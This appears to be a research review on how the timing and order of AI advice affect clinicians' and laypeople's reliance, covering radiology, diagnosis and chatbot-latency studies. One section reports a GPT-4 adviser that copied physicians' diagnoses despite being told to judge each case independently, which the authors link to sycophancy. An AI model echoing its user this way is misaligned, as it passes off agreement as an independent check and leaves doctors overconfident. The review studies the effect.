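| | AI-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| The same, critical findings only | 67% | 65% |
| The same, non-critical findings only | 76% | 65% |
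| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, where the answer key is most reliable.

The judge-first group followed the AI's flags less often. The six-point difference was significant at the lenient 10% level the researchers had set, but with so few radiologists it would be weak evidence on its own.

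Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% confidence cutoff gives a sharper test of the triangle's influence. The X-ray evidence for a finding at 60% can hardly be much stronger than for one at 59%, but only the finding at 60% gets a triangle. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. The judge-first group reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. Some of the judge-first group's jump probably comes from the images themselves, because that group added only 47 flagged findings after seeing the triangles. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is therefore a better measure of how much the triangle swayed people who saw it early.

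The order made almost no difference for critical findings, which are those that need immediate care. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may put more effort into these findings whatever the screen shows. They sorted the findings this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, seeing the AI's advice first had the least effect on the findings where a mistake would have been most serious, which left little for judging first to prevent.

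The judge-first group was four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right, though chance could easily explain either difference. If the AI was as accurate on these findings as it was overall (94%), it was right about 16 times as often as it was wrong (the ratio *a*/(1 − *a*)). A two-point loss on right advice, if real, would then take a gain of more than 30 points on wrong advice to offset.

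Overall accuracy is a poor guide in this experiment. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time and beaten both groups. Neither order had a clear advantage. The share of reported findings that were really present, a more informative measure, was 42% for AI-first and 39% for judge-first, against 52% for the AI alone. The two groups missed nearly the same share of the findings that were present (16% and 17%).

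### Why first answers rarely changed

The radiologists who judged first made 10,560 initial judgments and changed 70 after seeing the AI's advice. Most of the changes added a finding that the AI had flagged, and 18 withdrew one that it had not. The radiologists revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI initially disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were on most measures.

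Radiologists who judged first were also less inclined to ask a colleague. When a radiologist reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the judge-first group 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these averages depend on a few people. Still, disagreement with the AI seems to have warned people more effectively when they saw it before making up their minds. A colleague is also the closest thing a clinic has to a third party who weighs independent opinions, so fewer requests mean that fewer disagreements are properly examined.

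Fogliato and colleagues compare the second step to an interruption, because the radiologist has finished with an image and must reopen it, recall the reasons for each answer and weigh them again. They also cite research on why people dislike reversing a decision, including a study in which people who did so felt more regret even when the reversal had improved the outcome.

The screen design may have added to the problem. The radiologists had to finish all 33 answers before they could see any advice, so they had to go back through a long list to reconsider any of them. The advice was only a number and a triangle. A radiologist who has looked for an enlarged heart and not found one learns little from "63%". A drawn outline or a sentence of explanation would give them something to check against the image.

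Fogliato and colleagues would rather modify AI-first than insist on judge-first. They propose showing the advice from the start but asking radiologists for a written reason when they contradict high-confidence AI advice on a critical finding. This would add work in only a small number of cases. But radiologists would have to write a reason only when they disagree with the AI, not when they accept a wrong flag, so the requirement could make agreement even more tempting.

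### Physicians who did revise

The results of an experiment with physicians favoured judging first much more strongly. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues asked physicians to think aloud while making diagnoses. One group saw the AI's advice together with the clinical information, another saw it after making an initial diagnosis, and a control group had no AI. The judge-first group made the most accurate diagnoses, and its confidence matched its accuracy best, while the control group did worst.

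In the recordings, physicians in the judge-first group worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning, which helps explain the result. They were better than the AI-first group at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, which they could not have done by stubbornly sticking to that diagnosis. The result fits the account in which a first judgment gives people a hypothesis to test the advice against.

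Thinking aloud may have contributed. A doctor who has to explain each step to a researcher can't easily skip one, so the method is a mild forcing function. Both groups with AI had to think aloud, so the comparison between them is fair, but doctors on an ordinary shift don't narrate their reasoning and might benefit less from judging first. The physicians could also examine the AI's reasons, whereas the veterinary radiologists saw only percentages and triangles. That difference could explain much of the contrast between the two experiments, although the tasks and participants also differed.

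Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison with a chatbot in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They recruited 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

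The AI was GPT-4 with special instructions. It produced its own analysis of the case, then combined that analysis with the physician's answers in a table listing where the two agreed and criticisms of each diagnosis. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the analysis before answering. In the judge-first group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, and had to revise or confirm their answers.

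The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the judge-first group 82%. The 75% baseline came from the judge-first group's first answers, before they had seen any AI output. The trial had no separate group that worked without AI throughout, and nobody took a second look at a case without AI advice. Part of the judge-first group's improvement could therefore come from the second look itself.

The three-point difference between the orders was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI's advice first. The researchers planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference, so the trial can't establish that the two orders are equally good.

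AI-first was 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and the difference was statistically significant. This result is less certain than the main comparison because the researchers used a method that treats cases from the same physician as unrelated, while their main analysis allowed for differences between physicians. The interval they give, from about 1 to 16 points, is therefore probably too narrow.

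Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians were willing to change their minds. After the judge-first group saw the AI's analysis, its score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Fourteen of the 43 physicians never chatted with the AI after submitting a case, but all fourteen still changed some of their answers. Answering first evidently doesn't have to stop people from revising their answers. The instructions required the physicians to decide explicitly whether to revise or keep their first answer, and the table gave them a reason to reconsider by setting out the arguments on both sides.

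Physicians in this trial stood to gain from following the AI, which averaged 87% on its own, while physicians without it averaged 75%. When an adviser is that much better, a design that makes people agree with it more will usually raise their scores, even if they agree without thinking. The cases were also complete written summaries, which chatbots handle well, whereas a doctor in a clinic must decide what to ask and examine before there is a summary. Because graders scored each answer against a rubric, the results don't include a rate of overreliance that can be compared with those from other experiments.

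### When the AI copies the doctor

The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But in the judge-first group, the AI received those answers in the same message as the case, and the researcher who ran the sessions noticed that its supposedly independent list often resembled the physician's.

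To check this, the team sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and compared the AI's lists with the first answers of the judge-first physicians. When the AI had received those answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had received only the case, the figure was 3%, which shows how often a complete match happens by coincidence. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The 45-point difference in diagnoses is hard to dismiss, even though the sample came from only two of the six cases and the team devised the check after the trial.

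Here the AI anchored on the physician's judgment, rather than the other way around. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which researchers trace partly to training that rewards the answers people like. The anchoring limited what the AI could add, because it listed five diagnoses, and repeating three of the physician's left room for only two that the physician had not already considered.

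An invented example shows how copying spoils a second opinion. Take a question with two possible answers, a doctor who is right 70% of the time, and an AI that is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the doctor. When the two agree, they are right with probability

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56/0.62, or about 90%.

Now suppose that the AI repeats the doctor's answer in half of the cases and judges the rest independently. The two then agree much more often, but the answer they agree on is right only 78% of the time, so a doctor who takes agreement as confirmation will be too confident. The AI also contradicts the doctor in only 40% of the cases where the doctor is wrong, down from 80%, and the doctor has no way of noticing the drop.

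Copying also makes the two orders harder to compare. The judge-first physicians received advice that their own answers had already shaped, so it differed from the advice the AI-first physicians received. Some of AI-first's advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps could come from this difference rather than from the order.

Software can prevent the problem by getting the AI's advice before the AI can see the doctor's answer. The program sends only the case to the AI, hides the reply, and reveals it once the doctor has recorded a judgment. A separate request can then compare the two opinions without altering the original advice. The trial did not test this arrangement, but its AI-first group shows what the AI produces when it sees only the case. Telling the AI to ignore the doctor's answer is no substitute, because the trial did that and the problem still occurred.

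Image classifiers like the one for the dogs' X-rays avoid this problem because they take in only the image. A chatbot can still be influenced by the doctor's opinion even if it gives its advice first, because in practice the doctor often writes the case description. A doctor who describes the chest pain at length and mentions the patient's recent long flight only in passing may already be revealing a leaning. The trial gave everyone the same written cases, so it could not measure how large this effect is.

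### More deference, similar accuracy

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published by Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics in August 2026, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's skin diagnosis when they saw it before making their own. The study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* that month, seems to support judging first. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives a more complicated picture.

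The experiment had two parts. In one, 623 laypeople looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Groups received different kinds of explanation, including one written by a language model.

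All participants answered twice. The judge-first group answered alone and then again with the AI's advice, while the AI-first group answered with the advice and then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. This is a careful design because it gives both groups a second look at the case. In Everett and colleagues' trial, by contrast, only the judge-first group had to submit a complete answer before returning to the case.

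Final accuracy was nearly the same in both orders. For laypeople, the estimated difference was half a percentage point, with a confidence interval of about two points either way. For physicians, it was two points, but the interval ran from about nine points in favor of one order to five in favor of the other, so a moderate advantage for either is possible.

Xu and colleagues based their claim about deference on a different measure, calling participants deferential if they got at least some answers right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. Showing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this increase was not statistically significant after adjusting for other differences between participants. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 percentage points, in the groups that received explanations from the language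 model.

The 19-point rise amounts to only three or four physicians, because the physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 people in each. The measure can also count independent errors as deference, a problem it shares with counting matches with wrong advice but has to a greater degree. Without the AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so a physician who ignored the AI completely would have about a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing two given cases and could easily end up in the deferential group.

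The physicians' accuracy started at only 11.5%, so wrong advice could not reduce it much. Columbia DBMI presents the finding that it hardly fell as the protective effect of expertise. Underreliance was the larger problem for these physicians. With the AI's help, their first choice was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right in more than three-quarters of the cases. Many seem to have added its suggestion to their list without ranking it first, since their accuracy rose much further when any of the three diagnoses could count.

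Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their result clear evidence for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first. They report that seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. If that is true and overall accuracy was the same, seeing the suggestion first must have led to better outcomes when the AI was right. The veterinary radiologists' results followed the same pattern. This is a reason to have people judge first when following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, but not to expect fewer mistakes in total.

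### When a first answer protects, and when it gets in the way

In a judge-first design, advice can change the outcome only if it differs from the person's first answer. For a question with two options, write *h* for the person's accuracy alone and *a* for the AI's, and assume that they err independently. Let *c* be the share of helpful corrections the person accepts, and *m* the share of misleading ones. Final accuracy is then

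*h* + *c* × *a*(1 − *h*) − *m* × (1 − *a*)*h*.

The second term counts the mistakes that users correct because of the advice, and the third counts the right answers that they change to wrong ones because of it. The table shows the results for three invented pairs of user and AI. The "discerning" user accepts 75% of the helpful corrections and 25% of the misleading ones.

| User alone | AI alone | AI right when the two disagree | User never revises | User always yields | Discerning user |
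|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 63% | 70% | 80% | 84.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 89% | 70% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 31% | 90% | 80% | 91.5% |

Judging first works best in the top row, where the AI is somewhat better than the user but each makes mistakes the other can catch. A user who can tell good advice from bad then does better than the user or the AI would alone. The physicians in Yin and colleagues' experiment may have been in this position, since they could make that distinction and acted on it.

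In the middle row the AI is far better, so even a user who rejects every misleading correction would have to accept 88% of the helpful ones to match it. A user who revised in only 5% of disagreements, as the veterinary radiologists did, would finish at about 71% and lose nearly all the benefit of the AI's advice. Judging first would then have replaced overreliance with underreliance, and the user would lose more by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

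In the bottom row the user is better than the AI, and judging first mainly prevents harm. The AI is wrong in more than two-thirds of the disagreements, so the reluctance to revise is useful here. A user who keeps every first answer loses little, while one who always yields to the AI loses ten points. The user may be better than the AI when a specialist works with a general-purpose tool, or when the patient is of a kind that was rare in the AI's training data.

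Assuming that the person and the AI make errors independently is optimistic. A blurred X-ray or an unusual rash may mislead both, and then the AI's wrong advice matches the person's first answer and looks like confirmation. Judging first can't help in such cases, because there is no disagreement to examine. In tasks with many possible answers, such as the skin diagnoses, two wrong answers will often differ, so the user can at least see that something needs another look.

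The quantities in the formula also differ between workplaces, and a judge-first system makes it possible to measure them. It records the first answer, the advice and the final answer for every case, so a hospital that later learns the right diagnoses can calculate how accurate its doctors are alone and which corrections they accept. An AI-first system has no record of the first answer, so the hospital can't tell whether a doctor independently agreed with the AI or just followed it. The right diagnoses can be hard to establish. The answer key for the 40 X-rays of dogs required at least ten radiologists per image, and they still disagreed on many of the findings.

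## Does an enforced wait help by itself?

An enforced wait makes users spend time before deciding, as does asking them to judge the case before they see the AI's advice, but a wait doesn't require them to give an answer. It helps only if they work on the case in the meantime, and what they can usefully do depends on when the wait comes.

### Before the advice, after it, or whenever the user likes

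When the wait comes before the advice, the user has only the case to look at and can usefully spend the time working out an answer to test the advice against. The 2021 meal experiment used a 30-second wait of this kind. Such a wait loses its value if the case isn't on the screen or if the user has already finished with it.

When the wait comes after the advice, the user can see the case and the recommendation but can't accept it yet. They can use the time to check the recommendation against the evidence or read the explanation. However, they can no longer form an opinion without the AI's influence, and a user anchored on the AI's answer may spend the wait collecting reasons for it. Users can also wait out the lock with as little thought as people give to a confirmation box.

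A general instruction to take one's time doesn't enforce a wait. It adds little delay on easy cases, because the user can move on when ready. But it still lets the user, who tends to stop thinking too early, decide when to stop.

### The slow algorithm

The idea of a deliberately slow adviser comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues' 2019 paper, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes a series of online and in-person studies in which people did simple visual recognition tasks with an algorithm's advice. The algorithms were either good or bad, and separate groups received advice at different speeds. When the algorithm was slower, participants followed the good ones more and the bad ones somewhat less.

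This pattern is encouraging because the obvious alternative explanations don't fit it. If the delay had only made an algorithm seem more impressive, people would have followed the bad ones more as well, and if it had only made people stick to their own estimates, they would have followed the good ones less. In interviews, the in-person participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. They could do this because they had an image to look at.

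By Park's description, though, slowness did more to make people follow good algorithms than to make them reject bad ones, which matters for designers who want to reduce overreliance. The comparison was also between good and bad algorithms rather than between right and wrong recommendations from a single algorithm. Someone who keeps receiving poor estimates can learn to discount the source, but a general impression of an AI's quality doesn't help a doctor catch the occasional error when the AI is usually right.

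Buçinca and colleagues borrowed the idea for their 30-second wait, though their pooled results don't show its separate effect.

### Ten seconds before the advice and ten seconds after

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment with waits in both positions. People answered science questions, saw a simulated AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. They rated their trust in the AI out of 10 after each question, and the latest rating determined whether the software imposed a delay.

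When trust was below 5, some participants saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the AI's answer appeared, although no extra reasoning took place. The researchers hoped the message would persuade sceptical users to take the advice more seriously, but it barely improved their reliance or accuracy. When trust was above 8, some participants saw the AI's answer at once, with a request to consider it carefully, and had to wait ten seconds before giving their final answer. This pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

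These participants had recorded an initial answer before either delay began, which may explain why the wait before the advice failed and the wait after it worked, a result that seems to reverse what the hypothesis-testing account predicts. They had no new information and no unfinished task while the "thinking" message was displayed. During the later pause they could compare their answer with the advice, which mattered most when the two differed. The pause was in effect added to a judge-first design, so it may not help a user who sees the advice first and has no answer of their own.

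The test also doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, because the pause came with a request to think. The software imposed the pause only on people who trusted the AI a great deal, and showed the "thinking" message to people who trusted it little. A fair test of the delay's position would give both delays to the same kind of user.

### Doctors who were told to slow down

The best-known test of simply telling people to take more time comes from medicine. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Geoffrey Norman and colleagues gave 20 computer-based cases to just over 200 Canadian residents (doctors in specialist training). They told one year's group to work as quickly as possible without making mistakes, and the next year's group to be careful, thorough and reflective. The second group averaged 89 seconds per case, compared with 69 for the first, but diagnosed about the same share correctly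 (45.0%, compared with 44.5%).

The doctors followed the instruction, but the extra 20 seconds hardly helped. In both groups, wrong diagnoses took longer than right ones. Doctors evidently slow down on their own when a case is difficult, and by then the problem may be that they don't know the answer.

The two groups came from different years, so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. There was also no AI recommendation to check. A doctor with an AI adviser could use the 20 seconds to look for a flaw in its suggestion. Still, having no time limit didn't protect people from wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, so permission to think longer doesn't seem to be enough, with or without an AI.

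### Does a slow answer look like a better one?

An enforced wait may also change what the user thinks of the adviser. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* with 240 American crowdworkers who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each worked on three tasks with a chatbot. About half had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others had advisory ones, such as finding what was missing from a memo comparing a promotion with a new job. The chatbot began every reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then wrote at the same speed for everyone. A pulsing cursor was the only sign that a reply was coming.

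The delay barely changed what people did. They sent about as many prompts at 20 seconds as at 2, and copied the chatbot's text about as often. But it did change two of their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Delay before the reply | Thoughtfulness |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 |

Both longer delays differed significantly from 2 seconds. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, the only significant difference on that measure. All the groups used the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so the slower groups rated it higher because of its timing. When the researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them, 43 described it as the AI thinking or processing.

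Only five of the 140 said they had used the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan the next question. This is some evidence against the idea that people will reflect during a wait because they have nothing else to do. But these participants were waiting for a draft or advice they had asked for. They had no photograph to examine, and nobody had told them to use the time.

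NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, an article from the researchers' university, warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems. The experiment gives some reason for concern but doesn't show that this happens. Ratings of trust in the chatbot's information did not differ significantly between delays, and the tasks included no wrong recommendations for participants to accept or reject. The differences that were significant were only about a quarter to a third of a point, on ratings that were already high.

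### Why slow algorithms sometimes lose trust

Earlier research had found that people trust an algorithm's predictions less when they are slow. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In a typical study, people imagined forecasting a company's sales and read that a colleague or an algorithm had produced a forecast "immediately" or "after a long pause". In one study, participants rated the accuracy of slow human forecasts at 4.85 and fast ones at 3.34 on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the algorithm's slow forecasts at 4.69 and its fast ones at 4.91.

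The drop for algorithms is small, but it affected choices that involved money. In the last study, 200 people read an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with a stated computing time of either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. They picked three predictions and earned a small bonus for each that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their picks, compared with about half if speed hadn't mattered. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English league than the British participants did and so apparently relied more on speed as a clue.

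Slowness can make a chatbot seem more thoughtful but a forecasting algorithm seem less accurate, probably because of how hard people think each task is. Efendić and colleagues found that participants took a slow response as a sign of effort from both humans and algorithms. But 79% thought that predicting sales was easy for an algorithm, and 81% thought it was difficult for a human. Effort on a hard task suggests care. When a computer takes a long time over simple arithmetic, people have no reason to think the answer is better, and may suspect that something is wrong.

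Two smaller studies in the series tested this by telling participants how difficult each prediction was. When a prediction was difficult, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones. That result combines human and algorithmic predictions, so it is only indirect evidence about algorithms. But it fits the chatbot experiment, because advising a friend about a career change probably seems to require more thought than adding up sales figures.

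The studies also measured different things. People can find a reply more thoughtful without thinking it more likely to be correct, and Tan and colleagues found no significant change in trust. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. In the football studies, people only read about the delays. This isolates what people infer from an algorithm's slowness, but it leaves out the time a real wait gives them to think.

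The effect might also change as people get used to the delay. In another football study, one group read only about slow predictions and another only about fast ones. Participants rated the slow predictions 0.44 points lower in quality at the start and 0.78 points lower by the twelfth. Twelve predictions are too few to show whether a worker who meets the same delay hundreds of times would come to resent it or stop noticing it.

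### Waiting and watching

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, separated the length of a wait from what people see on the screen. They used records from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site showed some answers as the model wrote them and sometimes, at random, showed a stored answer all at once. Across 265 stored texts, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

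Extra waiting had no such benefit. When heavy traffic slowed the answers, the slower ones did not win detectably more votes, and Chen and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points per doubling of the wait. People seem to give credit for work they can watch, but little or none for extra waiting time. Voting between chatbots isn't the same as deciding whether to accept advice, but the result is relevant to any design that shows the AI at work during an enforced wait.

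Such a display could worsen overreliance. Suppose a user works during the wait and finds evidence that weighs six to one against the AI's recommendation. In the earlier worked example, an unbiased person with this evidence rightly overrode an AI that was right 80% of the time. If the delay makes the same AI seem 90% accurate, its recommendation carries odds of 9 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The overall odds in its favour then rise from 4/6 to 9/6, and the user accepts. This happens once the user believes the AI is more than 6/7, or about 86%, accurate. A fairly small increase in believed accuracy can therefore cancel the benefit of good work done during the wait, and a user who did no work trusts the AI more without having any new evidence.

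*Adjust for Trust* gives some evidence that this matters, since the correlation between people's trust and their overreliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 across its tasks. A correlation doesn't prove that raising trust would raise overreliance, but a designer should at least avoid advertising the AI while trying to make people more critical of it. The message in the meal experiment, "AI is processing the image", may have advertised the AI to some extent. Efendić and colleagues name image recognition as a task that is easy for people but was then difficult for algorithms, and a slow response on such a task should look like diligence.

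### How long should the wait be?

None of these experiments compared overreliance across several lengths of enforced wait, so they don't show which length works best. In principle, a wait before the advice should last about as long as the user needs to reach an answer, since advice that comes sooner may replace the user's unfinished thinking and a longer wait adds no benefit.

By this standard, 30 seconds was probably enough in the meal experiment. Sessions of 26 questions lasted 15 minutes on average, which is under 35 seconds per question even with the instructions and questionnaires included. A radiologist might need several minutes to read a scan but needs almost no time for an obvious fracture, so one fixed delay can't suit both.

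Unlike a wait before the advice, a wait after it only needs to give the user enough time to check the advice. A ten-second wait made a difference in *Adjust for Trust*, where each question was short and participants had already answered it. Checking a long explanation would take longer.

In the chatbot experiment, lengthening the wait from 9 to 20 seconds brought no further gain in thoughtfulness, and some people who waited 20 seconds wondered whether their internet connection had failed. On compar:IA, each doubling of the wait in the first exchange made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, with most of the drop occurring in the slowest fifth of waits. Those people did not know why they were waiting or for how long. A user who has a case to study and knows when the advice will arrive might tolerate a longer wait.

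### Is it acceptable to pretend that the AI is busy?

Both the meal experiment and *Adjust for Trust* told users that the AI was working when it wasn't. Researchers often need to conceal the purpose of a delay, because participants who know it may change their behaviour, but researchers can explain the deception afterwards. Tan and colleagues, for example, told participants the purpose of their experiment at the end and let them withdraw their data. A hospital that uses the same message every day has no equivalent point at which to explain it.

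The case for the message is that it protects the user. People accept a delay more readily if it seems unavoidable, and a small untruth about its cause may seem justified if the pause prevents a wrong diagnosis. Tan and colleagues call this benevolent deception and do not condemn it outright. They think its acceptability depends partly on whether a truthful alternative exists and how the deception affects long-term trust. They also cite a taxonomy of deceptive designs that includes "performative deliberation", in which software imitates mental effort and leads users to think it has done more reasoning than it has. Novices are probably more vulnerable to this than experts.

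An enforced wait can be explained truthfully. The screen could say, "Decide which ingredient you would replace. The AI's suggestion will appear in 30 seconds." This makes clear that the delay is deliberate and gives the user something to do during it. The false message implies that the user should sit back while the computer does the work, which is the opposite of what the designer wants. The honest message therefore looks like the better design, even to someone with no moral objection to the lie. The pause that worked in *Adjust for Trust* came with an open request to consider the advice. An experiment comparing true and false messages could still find a drawback to honesty, for instance that people resent a delay they know is artificial and stop paying attention.

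Users also need to be told the truth about a delay, because they can't tell from the delay itself whether it is meant to make them doubt the advice or trust it. Efendić, in *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, suggests calibrating a system's response time so that staff trust its predictions more, reasoning that algorithmic predictions tend to be more accurate than human ones.

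In an emergency, a delay can do harm even if the designer is honest about it, so the user needs a way to skip it. If a model actually needs 20 seconds to compute its answer, the designer doesn't have to add a delay. During those seconds, the screen can keep showing the case and ask the user what answer they expect.

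## How should a limited amount of time be divided among decisions?

An enforced wait lengthens one case without shortening any other, and someone with a full queue of invoices or scans can't keep that up for long. A time budget keeps the total time fixed, so every second added to one case has to come from another, and the designer must choose which cases to shorten.

Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people less time for cases on which the AI is confident. They based this rule on a model of anchoring and a small experiment on how time affects agreement with the AI, then tested it on several hundred people.

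### How time changes agreement with wrong advice

The model is the weighted form of Bayes' rule introduced earlier, *E*^α × *R*^β × *P*^γ, where *E* is the facts, *R* is the recommendation and *P* is the person's prior leaning. An anchored person has a β above 1.

How far above 1 it must be to cause a mistake depends on the case. If the person has no prior leaning and weighs the facts correctly, they accept the recommendation when *E* × *R*^β is greater than 1, or equivalently when

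β > ln(1/*E*) / ln *R*.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, *R* is 4. When the evidence is six to one against its answer, a β of 1.3 is enough to make the person accept it. When the evidence is twenty to one against it, β has to reach about 2.2. Mild anchoring therefore causes harm mainly in fairly close cases. As β grows further, the person eventually agrees with the AI every time, which is why Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by the rate of agreement on cases where people have reason to disagree.

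The formula has no term for time. The researchers based their prediction about time on the theory that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too early, so they ran an experiment to test whether extra seconds would help.

In one experiment, 47 crowdworkers learned to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. After 15 practice cases with feedback, each person decided 36 cases with the AI's prediction on screen. The cases came in blocks of nine, with a fixed time of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, and participants could not move on early.

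In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. People disagreed with these errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In a linear fit, disagreement rose by about one percentage point per additional second, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points.

The AI also made errors of its own, and extra time did not visibly help people catch them. Its displayed predictions were right in 21 of 36 cases (58.3%). Of the 15 wrong ones, eight were planted and seven were genuine mistakes. People disagreed with about 10% of the 28 unaltered predictions, however long they had. Even if all of those disagreements had been about genuine mistakes, people would have caught only about two-fifths of the seven. The planted errors were probably easier to catch because the facts in those cases pointed to the right answer, while the AI's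 own mistakes presumably involved students whose records were misleading.

The extra seconds also may not have weakened the anchor. To induce anchoring, the researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. Someone who believes this has good reason, without any bias, to treat the recommendation as evidence of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, in its favor. Suppose this person has read enough after 10 seconds to think the other evidence is three to one against the AI, and after 25 seconds eight to one. They would accept the advice at 10 seconds and reject it at 25, with β at 1 throughout. A comparison group working without the AI at each of the four times would have shown how much people gained just from reading more.

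How a designer should divide the time depends on which explanation is right, even if the only goal is for people to catch more errors. If people use the time to read, a long file needs more of it than a short one, however confident the AI is.

### The rule that follows the AI's confidence

More time can also lead people to reject good advice. Suppose some extra seconds on a case lower overreliance by Δ*o* and raise underreliance by Δ*u*. In a two-option task with an AI whose accuracy is *a*, the extra seconds improve the final answers when

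(1 − *a*)Δ*o* > *a*Δ*u*, that is, when *a* < Δ*o*/(Δ*o* + Δ*u*).

If 15 more seconds lower overreliance by 19 points, as they did for the planted errors, and raise underreliance by an assumed 5 points, the threshold is 19/24, or about 79%. Extra time helps on cases where the AI is right less often than that and does harm on the others.

The software can't check whether a given recommendation is right, so Rastogi and colleagues sort cases into low and high confidence, using the AI's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. They assume that more time never lowers a user's accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence cases. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to give each high-confidence case the minimum time and divide the remaining time among the low-confidence cases.

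The policy does at least as well as an equal split because it gives every low-confidence case more time and every high-confidence case less, and by assumption neither change can hurt. By a similar argument, it also does at least as well as assigning the long and short times at random.

The division of time therefore depends entirely on the assumption, which boldly implies that thinking longer about high-confidence cases never helps. The reasoning is that a user with no time would accept every recommendation and be exactly as accurate as the AI. If the AI is better than the user on those cases, more time mostly gives the user a chance to reject correct recommendations. Taken literally, this would justify a minimum time of zero for these cases. Rastogi and colleagues advise against that in practice because the AI's confidence may be wrong.

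### Sixty cases in twenty minutes

In a hypothetical example, a user has 20 minutes for 60 cases, or 20 seconds each. The AI is confident on 45 of them. Under the rule, the user spends 15 seconds on each of those, which takes 675 of the 1,200 seconds and leaves 35 seconds for each of the other 15 cases.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 12 of the 60 cases. Suppose also that the user catches 50% of wrong recommendations in 15 seconds, 55% in 20 and 70% in 35, a rise of one point per second, as in the experiment with planted errors. To keep the example simple, time has no effect on how often the user rejects right advice. The result depends on where the 12 errors are:

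| Errors among the 45 confident cases | Errors among the 15 unsure cases | Caught with 20 seconds each | Caught with 15 and 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 11 | 1 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

In the top row, the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. It is right on 87% of the cases where it is confident and 60% of the others, and the unequal split catches 0.6 more errors than an equal split. In the middle row, the AI is right 80% of the time whether or not it is confident, so the unequal split catches no more errors. In the bottom row, most of the errors are confident ones, so the unequal split leaves the user less time for the cases that need it and catches fewer errors.

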